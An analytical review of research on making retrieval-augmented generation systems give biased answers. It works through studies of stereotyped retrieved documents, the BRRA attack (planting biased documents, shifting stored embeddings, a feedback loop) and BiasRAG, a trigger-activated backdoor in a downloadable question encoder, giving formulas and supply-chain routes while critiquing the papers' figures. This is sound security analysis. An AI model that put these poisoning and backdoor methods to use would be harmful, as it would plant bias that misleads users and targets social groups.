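Here too, an average can conceal a shift. GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions fell only from 75.7% to 71.7%, but its Diff-Bias went from −9.3 to +7.1. The two scores imply that its accuracy rose on questions whose answer fit the stereotype and fell from about 80% to 68% on those whose answer contradicted it. The documents therefore outweighed a plain statement in the question in roughly one in eight of the contradicting cases. A clear context protects generators, but it protects the weaker ones only in part. On race, the disambiguated Diff-Bias rose from 3.4 to 13.3 for GPT-3.5 and from 1.1 to 9.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

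### Gender and race rose, age did not

The size of the effect also depended on the kind of stereotype. The following figures are average Diff-Bias scores on ambiguous questions for GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Instruct, Qwen-14B and Qwen-14B-Instruct:

| Kind of bias | No retrieval | Stereotyped set | Mixed set | Anti-stereotyped set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.4 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
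| Race | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Religion | 10.9 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Age | 31.9 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 11.3 |

Bias scores for gender and race start low and roughly triple when the models are given stereotyped documents. Zhang and colleagues take this as a warning that connecting a model to the wrong documents can undo careful work to reduce its bias. Developers have probably worked hardest on gender and race, which would explain the low starting scores, but the experiment does not test this.

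Age is the exception to the paper's general claim that stereotyped documents amplify every kind of bias. The five generators already leaned heavily toward age stereotypes, and the stereotyped documents barely changed their average score. GPT-3.5's score fell from 41.8 to 32.6. Age had the fewest sentences available for retrieval, but the anti-stereotyped ones cut the average by about two thirds, so relevant text was clearly reaching the models. The stereotyped sentences probably added little to the bias the models already had.

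The largest shifts came on subjects where the model showed little bias without the documents. The bias a model shows on its own is therefore a poor guide to where planted documents can do the most damage.

### How many stereotyped sentences it takes

For the gender questions, 49% of the sentences the main retriever returned from the mixed set were stereotyped. In each of the five generators, gender Diff-Bias rose as the stereotyped share went from none to about half to all. The mixed-set scores are also close to the midpoint between the scores at the two extremes. For gender, the midpoint is 7.4 and the mixed-set score is 6.2. For race, both are about 10, and for religion and age they differ by less than 2 points.

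A balanced collection is therefore far less harmful by this measure than a stereotyped one. In the first version's results for fourteen generators, the mixed set raised the gender score for five and lowered it for nine. The mixed set did not restore the "unknown" answers, though. GPT-3.5 gave them on 28% of questions with both the mixed set and the stereotyped one.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved sentences, testing 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Instruct and Qwen-14B. With the stereotyped set, Diff-Bias jumped at three sentences and began to fall after five, most clearly in Qwen-14B. They attribute this pattern to relevance, since the top few sentences match the question closely and lower-ranked ones match it progressively less. But accuracy on ambiguous questions generally kept falling as the list grew, so longer lists made the models guess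 more often, though less one-sidedly.

Every sentence the system retrieved was stereotyped, whether it retrieved three or thirty, so the test doesn't quite show that planting three documents is enough for an attacker. Mixing three stereotyped documents with seven ordinary ones would be a different and more realistic test, and the figures from the mixed set suggest that the other documents retrieved matter a good deal.

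### Three retrievers

Zhang and colleagues ran the gender questions on the mixed set with three retrievers: the OpenAI embeddings, BM25 and Contriever, the embedding model that Zhong and colleagues found so easy to fool. Stereotyped sentences made up 49% of those retrieved with the OpenAI embeddings, 46% with BM25 and 59% with Contriever.

BM25 returned the fewest stereotyped sentences but gave the highest Diff-Bias in four of five generators. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 17.4 with BM25, 11.3 with the OpenAI embeddings and 9.8 with Contriever. The paper concludes that word matching is more sensitive to social bias than embeddings.

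That conclusion depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 also answered "unknown" more often with BM25, on 40% of questions against 28% with the OpenAI embeddings. Splitting its wrong answers as before gives stereotyped answers on 39% of questions and reversed answers on 21% with BM25, compared with 42% and 31% with the embeddings. BM25 had a higher Diff-Bias, even with slightly fewer stereotyped answers, because it led to far fewer reversed ones. On this evidence, an operator who wants the fewest unfounded guesses would prefer BM25 despite its higher Diff-Bias.

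### Chinese and Japanese

To test other languages, Zhang and colleagues machine-translated the English sentences and used CBBQ and JBBQ, the Chinese and Japanese counterparts of BBQ. The table gives average Diff-Bias on ambiguous questions for GPT-3.5, Qwen-7B-Instruct, Qwen-14B and Qwen-14B-Instruct.

| Language | No retrieval | Stereotyped set | Mixed set | Anti-stereotyped set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
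| Chinese | 9.8 | 34.0 | 13.2 | −6.6 |
| Japanese | 2.8 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 6.8 |

The stereotyped set raised the scores of all four generators in both languages. The sharpest rise in the study was in Chinese, where Qwen-7B-Instruct went from 7.8 to 46.0. The anti-stereotyped set also had a strong effect in Chinese, turning all four scores negative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that translation may have added bias to the documents, but that alone seems unlikely to make the generators more responsive in both directions. The Chinese questions differ from the English ones and may leave more room for the documents to determine the answer.

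In Japanese, the anti-stereotyped documents made all four generators lean more toward stereotypes, the opposite of the expected effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the translations. Japanese speakers often drop pronouns when the context makes them clear, and a sentence that no longer indicates whom it is about can't contradict a stereotype about that group. If this explanation is right, the generators were reacting more to the topic than to the claim. The basic result holds in three languages, but differences in its size between languages could reflect the translations and question sets as much as the models.

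### Prejudice or reliance on context

A generator might give more stereotyped answers because the documents trigger a bias it learned in training, or because it uses whatever is in its prompt. The anti-stereotyped set helps distinguish these explanations. If the documents only triggered a learned bias, the model's answers would shift little toward sentences that contradict that bias.

The anti-stereotyped set influenced most of the models, lowering the gender Diff-Bias of thirteen of the sixteen generators. Some ended up leaning the other way, such as Qwen-14B, which went from +3.8 to −4.5. The large drop on age and the mixed scores near the midpoint are consistent with this influence.

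Qwen-7B-Instruct, Qwen-72B-Instruct and o4-mini were exceptions, as their gender scores did not fall. On average, stereotyped documents moved gender scores by about 10 points and anti-stereotyped ones by only 4. For race, the figures were 11 and less than 1. Some of this difference may be due to prejudice, since a model that leans toward the stereotype and starts guessing more often will produce more stereotyped answers whatever it reads. But according to Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the documents, the anti-stereotyped set was only weakly anti-stereotyped, and that would produce the same imbalance without any prejudice.

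Earlier work on factual questions suggests that models rely on the documents they are given. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that language models readily accept evidence that contradicts their memory when they see no other evidence. When they see evidence on both sides, they tend to favor the side that matches their memory. *Task Matters* (2025), which reviews later studies, adds that models also favor the answer that more of the documents support. The documents in the stereotyped set all support the same answer, so one would expect the models to follow them. The preference for remembered answers is harder to find in the results for mixed documents, perhaps because a model has no memory of which person in an invented story was the secretary.

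Sentences without any stereotype can also change a model's guesses about gender. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in "he" or "she" for a person whose gender the text leaves open, such as a mechanic who calls a customer. Without further context, four models' choices correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role seems. Kumar and colleagues then added a sentence that gave the gender of the other person, here the customer. Although this sentence gave no information about the mechanic, the correlation with stereotypes weakened in every case and disappeared in most. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent reliance on stereotypes may be shallow.

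Their test forced a choice between two pronouns, with no "unknown" option, and the largest model had about 20 billion parameters. Even so, the result weakens the idea that a shift after retrieval must come from a fixed prejudice. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found something similar with other material. On the same test items, the stereotype rates of DeepSeek and Grok changed by more than 12 percentage points depending on whether the prompt implied that the listener was similar or dissimilar, while those of Claude Haiku hardly changed.

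Reliance on context better explains most of the change in direction that Zhang and colleagues measured. It explains less of the drop in "unknown" answers, which occurred whichever way the documents leaned and exposed each model's own bias more often. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, but it matters to a developer because training a model to produce fewer stereotypes would reduce the bias in its guesses without necessarily stopping it from relying on a document.

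## June 2025: an attack that writes biased documents and raises their ranking

Zhang and colleagues tested sixteen models with a collection that held only stereotyped sentences, so the models could retrieve nothing else. An attacker usually has to get a few biased documents ranked above many legitimate ones. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues published the Biased Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA), which is meant to do this. It writes biased documents, raises their ranking and changes how the generator receives them.

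The paper opens with the example of a question about victims of domestic violence. A compromised system might favour documents that depict women as the victims, and its answer would then show the same bias.

### The stages of the attack

1. The attacker generates documents and scores each one on how credible it reads, how authoritative it appears and how strongly it pushes a model toward the biased answer.
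2. The attacker shifts the stored embeddings of the planted documents toward the embedding of the question.
3. The planted documents go into the index ahead of all the others.
4. A prompt presents the retrieved documents to the generator as fact.
5. The system's biased answers go back into the knowledge base as new documents, which later questions can retrieve.

In PoisonedRAG's terms, the second and third stages help meet the retrieval condition, and the first and fourth help meet the generation condition. The scoring in the first stage addresses a problem Xue and colleagues ran into when GPT-4 mostly ignored invented abuse of a politician. The three scores can conflict, because a more extreme claim may push harder toward the biased answer, but it reads less like something from a reliable source.

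Putting documents first in the index normally has little effect. A search that compares the question with every document sorts the results by score, so index order only breaks ties. The order matters more if the software passes documents to the generator in index order or stops searching once it has enough matches.

The prompt is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' prompt, which warned the generators that the sentences might contain stereotypes. This could explain part of any difference between the two studies' results.

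### Moving a stored embedding

The second stage is the most unusual. Zhong and colleagues searched for text whose embedding would land close to many questions. BRRA leaves the text alone and edits the embedding. The attacker takes the part of the document's vector $h_d$ that points in the direction of the question $h_q$ (its projection) and adds it again, λ times over:

$$h_d'=h_d+\lambda\,\frac{h_d\cdot h_q}{\lVert h_q\rVert^2}\,h_q$$

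If a question has the vector (1, 0) and a document has the vector (0.5, 0.866), both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The projection of the document onto the question is (0.5, 0). Adding this projection to the document once gives (1, 0.866), which has length 1.32, and raises the similarity to 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Adding it three times gives (2, 0.866) and raises the similarity to about 0.92.

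For any starting similarity $c$, the new one is

$$c'=\frac{(1+\lambda)\,c}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)^2c^2+1-c^2}}$$

The shift therefore helps most when the document is already somewhat relevant. A document that starts with a similarity of 0.1 only reaches 0.37 when the attacker adds the projection three times. One that starts at 0 doesn't move, and one that starts below 0 moves further from the query.

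The size of the shift needed also depends on the similarity scores of the legitimate documents. If the highest of these is 0.8, the document in the example needs a λ above about 1.3 to rank above it. Wang and colleagues do not report their λ, so the strength of their shift is unknown.

The attack is even stronger against systems that rank by the dot product alone (the numerator of the cosine), as Karpukhin and colleagues did. The document's score rises from 0.5 to 1 with one addition and to 2 with three, while an unaltered document of length 1 cannot score above 1. A database that rescales every vector to length 1 would remove this extra advantage.

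The edited embedding no longer matches the text. A person reading the document will see nothing odd about its ranking, but an operator who re-encodes the collection will restore the original embedding. Because the database stores embeddings before any question arrives, the attacker must either know roughly what users will ask or edit the embeddings while the system is running.

### A black box with the lid off

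Wang and colleagues describe the language model as a black box. This is true of the generator but misleading about the attack as a whole, because the stored embeddings, the order of the index and the prompt are all inside the operator's system. In PoisonedRAG, the black-box attacker could only add text.

Even adding text can be difficult. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many RAG systems search a fixed or specialized collection that few people can write to. Far fewer people can also edit the vectors and the prompt. A plausible attacker would be an employee, a contractor with administrator rights or someone who had already broken into the system. A supplier of collections with precomputed embeddings could carry out the second stage, but would not normally control the customer's prompt.

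Anyone who controls the prompt can more simply tell the generator what to answer. Planting documents could still help an insider avoid suspicion, because a few biased documents could pass for a careless choice of sources, while a biased instruction in the prompt is obvious to the next person who reads the code.

The full attack is therefore best read as an estimate of how far someone with wide access could push a system. It is poor evidence of what a stranger could do by editing a wiki page, because Wang and colleagues did not measure any stage separately. Testing the same documents with an ordinary prompt and unmodified embeddings would have been enough to start with.

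### How much the answers changed

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-8B as generators, with questions from BBQ and StereoSet. The table gives three of the reported bias selection rates to show the range. The counts are inferred from the percentages, and the intervals are calculated with the Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples.

| Generator and questions | Before the attack | Under attack | Counts that fit | 95% interval before | 95% interval under attack |
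|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BBQ gender, positive questions | 33% | 80% | 5 and 12 of 15 | 15–58% | 55–93% |
| Llama-3-8B, StereoSet "age" | 20% | 90% | 4 and 18 of 20 | 8–42% | 70–97% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, StereoSet "age" | 5% | 50% | 1 and 10 of 20 | 1–24% | 30–70% |

Most of Wang and colleagues' BBQ rates are multiples of 1/15, and their StereoSet rates are multiples of 1/20. This pattern would be unlikely with hundreds of questions per test, which suggests the samples were tiny, although Wang and colleagues do not present them that way. One of their BBQ tables also contains the values 12 and −0.7333. Twelve stereotyped answers and one reversed answer out of 15 would produce both values (12/1 = 12 and (1 − 12)/15 ≈ −0.7333).

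The effect is visible despite the small samples. The intervals in each StereoSet pair are well apart, and those in the BBQ pair barely overlap. If the test used the same 15 BBQ questions before and after the attack, at least seven answers must have switched to the stereotype, which is unlikely to be chance unless several others switched back. But the samples are too small for precise estimates. GPT-4o-mini's true rate under attack could be anywhere from a little over half to more than nine in ten, so small differences between models or categories aren't meaningful here. The intervals may also be too narrow, because BBQ builds its questions from templates and the 15 questions could include several near-copies.

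Neither dataset is short of questions, and GPT-4o-mini is a cheap model to run.

The "positive" questions in the table appear to be BBQ's reversed versions, such as who was comfortable with the phone. Parrish and colleagues included these because a model might pick the disadvantaged group whatever the question. The stereotyped answer to the phone question is the grandson, so a model that named the grandfather only because the documents mentioned grandfathers so often would lower the bias selection rate.

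A rise to 80% on positive questions therefore suggests that GPT-4o-mini did more than name the group the documents mentioned most. This inference holds only if the attack used the same documents for both kinds of question. BRRA scores documents by how effectively they produce the biased answer, so an attacker could also write separate documents for each kind.

### Age questions from a dataset without an age category

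Another problem with the StereoSet results is that StereoSet has no age category. Nadeem and colleagues' list of terms does include "grandfather" and "grandmother" under gender, and "pensioner" under profession. Wang and colleagues may have gathered such items into their own age category, in which case there are no other StereoSet results on age to compare with theirs.

The rates before the attack are also hard to reconcile with those from the original test, in which Nadeem and colleagues found that models such as BERT and GPT-2 preferred the stereotype in 47% to 64% of cases overall. Qwen's rate was 5%, so either it chose the anti-stereotype almost every time or, more likely, the adapted questions allowed a neutral answer.

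If a neutral option was available, the tenfold increase is a serious failure, because Qwen went from nearly always avoiding the stereotype to choosing it half the time. In the original format, an ideal model would score 50%.

### The comparison with other attacks

Wang and colleagues compared BRRA's 80% with 57% for plain corpus poisoning and 75% for prompt injection, in which the attacker plants a command for the generator. BRRA's 80% matches 12 of all 15 questions, but neither of the lower figures is a multiple of 1/15. They match 4 of 7 and 6 of 8, which is what one would get by leaving out the questions that the model answered with "can't be determined".

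If so, the table mixes two ways of counting. Assuming 15 questions for each attack, and one reversed answer for BRRA as above, a consistent count would look like this:

| Attack | Published rate | Share of all 15 questions | Share of answers that picked a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain corpus poisoning | 57% | 27% | 57% |
| Prompt injection | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| BRRA | 80% | 80% | 92% |

Either method widens BRRA's lead, so the published figures, if wrong, understate it. As published, BRRA's 12 of 15 and prompt injection's 6 of 8 are statistically indistinguishable. Counted over all 15 questions, BRRA leads 12 to 6, and two equally strong attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

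The corrected figure of 27% for plain poisoning would be below the 33% that GPT-4o-mini reached with no attack, if the comparison used the same model and questions. On factual questions, PoisonedRAG got models to give its planted wrong answer in 97% of cases. It may be much harder to get a model to repeat a planted stereotype than a planted fact, or the comparison may have used a weak version of plain poisoning.

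BRRA also used edited embeddings and a favourable prompt, which ordinary corpus poisoning does not include. Its lead over attackers with less access therefore doesn't show that its biased documents were better written.

### Perfect retrieval without embeddings

Wang and colleagues report that the planted documents had a retrieval rate of 100% with BM25. BM25 does not use embeddings, so the shifted embeddings cannot explain this result.

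Something else must have caused the retriever to return the planted documents. They may have repeated the words of the questions, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. The collection may have held few legitimate documents on the same subjects, or the software may have favoured whatever came first in the index. Wang and colleagues don't report the size of the collection or the number of planted documents. In the extreme case, if the collection held no more than k documents, the retriever would return all of them for every question, and any attack would have a perfect retrieval rate.

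For the same reason, a high rate with embedding retrievers would be weak evidence that the shift works. The experiment doesn't compare that rate with how often the planted documents reached the top-k before the shift. The geometry shows that the shift can raise a document's rank, but without this comparison, the experiment doesn't show that the shift was needed.

### Feeding biased answers back

The last stage turns the attack into a loop. If $K_t$ is the knowledge base in round $t$ and $A_t$ is the set of biased answers that the system gives in that round, then

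$$K_{t+1}=K_t\cup A_t$$

Each round is meant to leave more biased text for the next to retrieve. Wang and colleagues state the loop as an equation but report no results by round, so it is unknown whether the bias grew, levelled off or faded.

A basic RAG system has no such loop because it only reads documents. One could form if the operator indexed old answers, for example by adding resolved support conversations to a help collection, or if users published answers on websites that the system later searches.

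The loop could also add only so much bias. When planted documents fill the top-k, everything the generator reads is already biased. Replacing some of that text with the system's own answers would, if anything, dilute the bias, since a fifth of the answers in the GPT-4o-mini test did not follow the stereotype. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest this, because their average Diff-Bias rose by only about 8 points when the retrieved gender sentences went from about half stereotyped to all stereotyped. Answers that lean so slightly toward the stereotype would make a much more balanced collection than the sentences that produced them.

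The loop would be more useful to an attacker in other ways. It could produce biased answers to questions that the planted documents did not cover, and it could keep the bias going after the operator found and deleted those documents. A simple test would be to run the attack for a few rounds, remove the planted documents and ask the questions again.

Research on loops without an attacker gives some reason to take the idea seriously. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated such a loop, starting with human-written collections and adding answers from five language models over ten rounds. Human-written text fell to less than 10% of the top 50 results. The retriever made a large difference early on. After the first batch added five model-written texts for each question from Natural Questions, those texts took 81% of the top five places with BGE, an embedding retriever, and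 34% with BM25.

The overall share of correct answers stayed about the same, but the answers to individual questions stopped changing. By the last rounds, the retrieved documents almost always contained the correct answer for questions the models got right and almost never did for questions they got wrong. A stereotyped answer could become fixed in the same way, although Chen and colleagues tested only factual questions. Later work suggests that an accuracy check may miss such a change. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) made 67% of a collection AI-written and found that over 80% of the retrieved text was AI-written, while answer accuracy stayed stable.

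In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), two researchers at a marketing firm, provide the most direct measurement of such a loop. They had a model answer open questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. They then turned an answer into an article, gave it to the same model as a source and repeated the process. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same things or, for questions without such a list, when every pair of answers they checked had essentially the same meaning. Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. In a control without the model's own articles, the answers stayed varied.

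A single article by the model was often enough to start a collapse. In one set of 101 questions, the share that collapsed rose from 3% to 23% after the model's own article replaced one of the five to ten sources. In the most realistic version, where the model's articles competed with the original sources in a search, 77% of the same questions had collapsed by the end. Druck and Smith found that the models cited their own articles more than the originals even after controlling for quality.

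This effect of fed-back text is much stronger than Zhang and colleagues' figures would suggest, but it concerns the variety of answers, not stereotypes. Repeated runs of the Twitch question settled on different sets of names, so the loop seems to have locked in whichever answer got ahead by chance. An attacker might be able to choose which answer gets ahead. On an ambiguous BBQ question, though, a cautious model's most common answer is "unknown", so the loop could just as well settle on that. New human writing might also slow a collapse on the real web, and the simulations added none.

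The closest case that involves social bias is a chatbot's long-term memory, which stores past conversations and retrieves the relevant ones later. Here the system does write what it will later read. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models with three kinds of memory over 100 exchanges each. The user asked ordinary test questions, some of them set in a biased story, such as a complaint blaming a personal setback on a social group.

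Every 20 exchanges, Ma and colleagues tested the models on decisions such as predicting the salaries of people who differed in only one social attribute. The models' bias grew over time and spread to kinds unrelated to the stories. The researchers kept the test answers out of the memory, so the testing could not have caused the growth. But the simulated user kept adding biased stories throughout, so the memory would have filled with them even if the models' replies had contributed nothing. Stopping the stories halfway would have shown whether the stored replies could sustain the bias by themselves.

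## September 2025: a tampered search encoder combined with planted documents

*Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasRAG, an attack that combines planted documents with a backdoor in the encoder that embeds users' questions. The developer unknowingly installs the tampered encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the system. The full BRRA attack, described three months earlier, requires the attacker to edit embeddings and a prompt inside someone else's system.

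### How a tampered encoder reaches a developer

Most developers download a pretrained encoder from a public site such as Hugging Face and perhaps train it a little further on their own data. In BiasRAG, the attacker publishes an encoder that looks useful, such as one specialized in a particular field. Once download counts suggest that people are using it, the attacker plants documents where operators collect text, such as on pages that web crawlers visit. The biased answers are meant to appear only when a question about the chosen group also contains the trigger, a short meaningless string.

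Much of this attack depends on luck. The attacker can see from download counts how many people took the encoder, but not who they are or which documents they index, and so may have to plant text in widely copied sources and hope those people index it. Users are also unlikely to type a meaningless string, but Bagwe and colleagues suggest that the trigger could arrive in a web link's parameters or in text that people copy and paste. The trigger could also be an ordinary phrase, which more users would type, but somebody testing the system might type it too.

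Other studies of tampered retrievers make the supply-chain risk more credible. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) had already combined a backdoored retriever with planted texts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, did the same with systems that retrieve code examples. Their planted snippets made up less than 0.05% of the collection but appeared in the top five results in 51.29% of targeted cases, while performance on other queries hardly changed. Scanning a downloaded model for malicious code doesn't detect these backdoors, because they are in its parameter values.

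### Three training goals

BiasRAG trains the question encoder with three losses, all of which use the contrastive form common in training retrievers:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\,h_q\cdot h_+}}{e^{\,h_q\cdot h_+}+\sum_i e^{\,h_q\cdot h_i}}$$

Here $h_q$ is the question's embedding, $h_+$ is the embedding of the text the question should move toward, and each $h_i$ is the embedding of a text it should move away from. *BadRAG* used a loss of the same kind to shape a passage, whereas BiasRAG uses it to change the encoder.

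The target loss trains the encoder to move questions about the chosen group, when they contain the trigger, toward words that express the bias and away from other texts, including the relevant document. Suppose such a question starts with a dot product of 5 with the relevant document, 2 with a bias word and 1 with an unrelated document. The fraction is then about 0.05 and the loss about 3.1. If training changes the three products to 3, 6 and 1, the fraction rises to about 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.055.

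The non-target loss uses questions about other groups, also with the trigger, and keeps them close to their relevant documents so that the trigger does not affect them. The clean loss uses questions about the chosen group without the trigger, and moves them toward their relevant documents and away from the bias words. The attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the three losses.

BiasRAG changes only the question encoder. The document encoder stays fixed, as it usually does in RAG systems because re-embedding a large collection takes a lot of computation. Re-encoding the documents would undo BRRA's edited embeddings, but it would not stop BiasRAG.

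Each planted document targets many questions about the group, whereas each of PoisonedRAG's targets a single question. The attacker searches for text that lies close to these questions, reads naturally and makes the answers more biased. In one of the paper's examples, the system has to describe an American actress. It lists her professions when the trigger is absent, but adding the trigger makes it also praise her charm and her willingness to play a devoted wife, which it takes from a planted passage.

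The published formulas appear to contain errors. The formula for the planted documents minimizes a score that is supposed to measure bias, although the attack aims to increase bias. The clean loss is summed over questions about other groups, but the text describes it as covering the target group. These may only be typing errors, but Bagwe and colleagues withheld the full code to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily check.

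### Why an ordinary fairness test would miss the fault

A common way to test fairness is to change the group mentioned in a question and see whether the system behaves differently. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applied this method to RAG systems with small language models. About 29% of the changes led to unfair retrieval, and up to 33% led to unfair final answers. Changes to race accounted for nearly half of the failures.

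Such a test can find an encoder's everyday biases, but it would miss a backdoor because none of its questions contain the trigger. The clean loss could make a tampered encoder look fairer than an untampered one, since it trains the encoder to keep ordinary questions about the target group away from the bias words.

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested tampered retrievers with and without a trigger. The retrievers changed answer quality on ordinary questions by at most 1.92 points, but the trigger lowered it by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The researchers planted no documents, and they measured correctness, not bias.

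### Results in text generation and question answering

Bagwe and colleagues used the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues with GPT-3.5 as the main generator. They tested text generation mainly on BOLD and question answering on BBQ, and ran each experiment three times. The success rate is the share of answers under attack that contain at least one word from a list of bias words, minus the same share for an untampered system.

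| Task | Target group, with trigger | Other groups, with trigger | Target group, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 90.05% | 6.92% | 22.02% |
| Question answering | 75.09% | 12.67% | 15.19% |

The first two columns show a strong effect that is mostly limited to the target group. The last column is less favourable to the attacker because, by the paper's definition, 22 more answers in every 100 about the target group contained a listed word even without the trigger. A fairness test that compared the system with an untampered one could well detect a rise of that size.

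The last column, however, may not measure what the definition describes. PoisonedRAG, one of the comparison attacks, scores 87.73% in that column for text generation but 13.84% with the trigger. It doesn't use a trigger, so the two figures should be similar. In the fine-tuning test, the same measure is 87.10% for an untampered system, which by definition should score zero against itself. Some of these figures may be mislabeled accuracy scores.

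In the religion tests, a planted document reached the top five results for 73.5% of questions containing the trigger. This retriever had been hard to attack in earlier work, including *BadRAG*. Tampering with the encoder probably explains much of the higher success rate, but *BadRAG* counted only passages ranked first, and Bagwe and colleagues don't report how many documents they planted.

### Groups, generators and further training

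The attack worked on all four target groups and with three kinds of language:

| Kind of language | Jewish people | Women | Elderly people | African Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 85.2% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 72.0% |
| Toxic | 83.8% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| Derogatory | 88.6% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 68.1% |

When Jewish people were the target, the rates for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus stayed between 5.8% and 9.6%. The differences between target groups are harder to interpret because each group has its own questions and planted documents, so they don't show that models are more prejudiced against Jewish people than against African Americans.

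Bagwe and colleagues also ran the attack with five generators, including Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Llama:

| Generator | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.5% | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.3% | 74.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Llama 2 | 84.2% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| Vicuna | 90.5% | 94.4% | 93.4% |

GPT-2, by far the weakest model, was the least affected. It also had the lowest accuracy, so it may have made less use of the retrieved text. Nothing in the results suggests that a more capable generator resists the attack, but all five models date from 2023 or earlier.

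The prompt may also have helped the attack, because it instructed the generator to answer from the retrieved documents without asking it to check them. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *DisarmRAG* that common instructions, such as to verify the retrieved text or use real-world knowledge, reduced the average success of earlier poisoning attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. Those attacks planted false facts, which a model can check against what it learned in training. A model has no prior knowledge of the invented people in a BBQ story, so the same instructions might help less against stereotypes.

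Bagwe and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder further to test whether the backdoor would survive additional training by a developer. The success rate was 59.21% after 10 steps and 60.10% after 20. If each step used 16 examples, as in the original training, 20 steps covered only 320 examples. A developer adapting an encoder to a new field would probably use far more, so the test provides little evidence about whether the backdoor would survive in practice.

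### A word list that includes praise

The success rate depends on the word lists, and the one for stereotypes is very broad. It includes praise, such as "honest", and everyday words such as "popular" and "religious". Its last few dozen entries match an adjective list in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), in the same order and with the same stray noun, "knowledge". It looks like a general list of adjectives for describing people rather than a list of stereotypes about any of the target groups. The derogatory list similarly mixes slurs with neutral words such as "therapist".

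An answer that mentions a stereotype to reject it also counts as a success. An accurate statement that a Jewish festival is a religious occasion counts too, if the untampered system's answer contained no listed word. Subtracting the untampered system's score removes words that would have appeared anyway, but it doesn't separate a biased answer from one that is merely longer or uses more adjectives. Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would have made their findings more reliable.

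The headline figure is also surprising with such a broad list, because the difference can reach 90 points only if at most about 10% of the untampered system's answers contained any listed word. That is possible, since the prompt asked for short answers, but the experiments may instead have used a narrower list than the published one.

The retrieval results are another reason for caution. The lowest success rate in the religion tests was 82.9% (a second table gives 83.8% for the same test), but a planted document was in the top five results for only 73.5% of questions. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 9% of questions counted as successes even though the generator received no planted document. The tampered encoder may have retrieved other biased passages, or ordinary ones that happened to contain a listed adjective.

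For question answering, the success rate doesn't measure how many answers were stereotyped. BiasRAG works on this task by making the generator name the target group, which on BBQ can be the stereotyped answer, the reversed answer or the correct one. Bagwe and colleagues report neither Diff-Bias nor the share of "unknown" answers, so the 75.09% can't be compared with the shifts that Zhang and colleagues measured. Like Hu and colleagues, they adapted BBQ by attaching answers to the documents, so the generator may have copied the format here as well.

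### Removing one half of the attack

Bagwe and colleagues also tested each half of BiasRAG separately in text generation. The attack succeeded on 59.20% of questions with only the planted documents and on 61.29% with only the tampered encoder. The first figure matters more for most operators because anybody who can get text into the collection could try planting documents, even if the operator never downloads a tampered encoder.

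The second figure is puzzling, because an encoder can only retrieve documents already in the collection. Either the collection contained plenty of biased text, or the encoder retrieved harmless passages that contained words from the list.

Bagwe and colleagues conclude that the two halves reinforce each other and don't merely add up. The numbers are weak evidence for this. If each half worked independently on about 60% of questions, at least one would work on about 84%:

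$$1-(1-0.592)(1-0.613)\approx0.84$$

The full attack reached 90.05%, with a reported spread of 4.53 points over three runs. That is only slightly more than independence would predict.

The comparison with earlier attacks is also doubtful. Bagwe and colleagues describe *TrojanRAG* as tampering with the generator, but Cheng and colleagues tampered with the retriever instead. When Cheng and colleagues tested their attack on BBQ, the generators matched the attacker's answer exactly 94% of the time on average. The attack scored 45.34% on the same dataset when the BiasRAG paper used it for comparison. The two papers measure success differently, but a gap this large suggests that the adapted version may have been weaker than the original.

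### Figures that disagree

Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other:

- The table for the test of the two halves gives 90.05% for the full attack, but the text beside it gives 93.41%. The second number also appears as the result for Vicuna on race, so it may be a copying error.
- GPT-3.5 has a success rate of 90.05% on BOLD in the main results and 78.74% in a comparison of generators on the same dataset.
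- The 90.05% is higher than all twelve results by group and kind of language, so it can't be an average of them.
- The text gives a success rate of 72.03% for stereotyped language about gender. In the table, that is the figure for race, and the one for gender is 74.91%.
- The tests of filtering and question rewriting start from a success rate of 59.20% with no defence, not from 90.05%.

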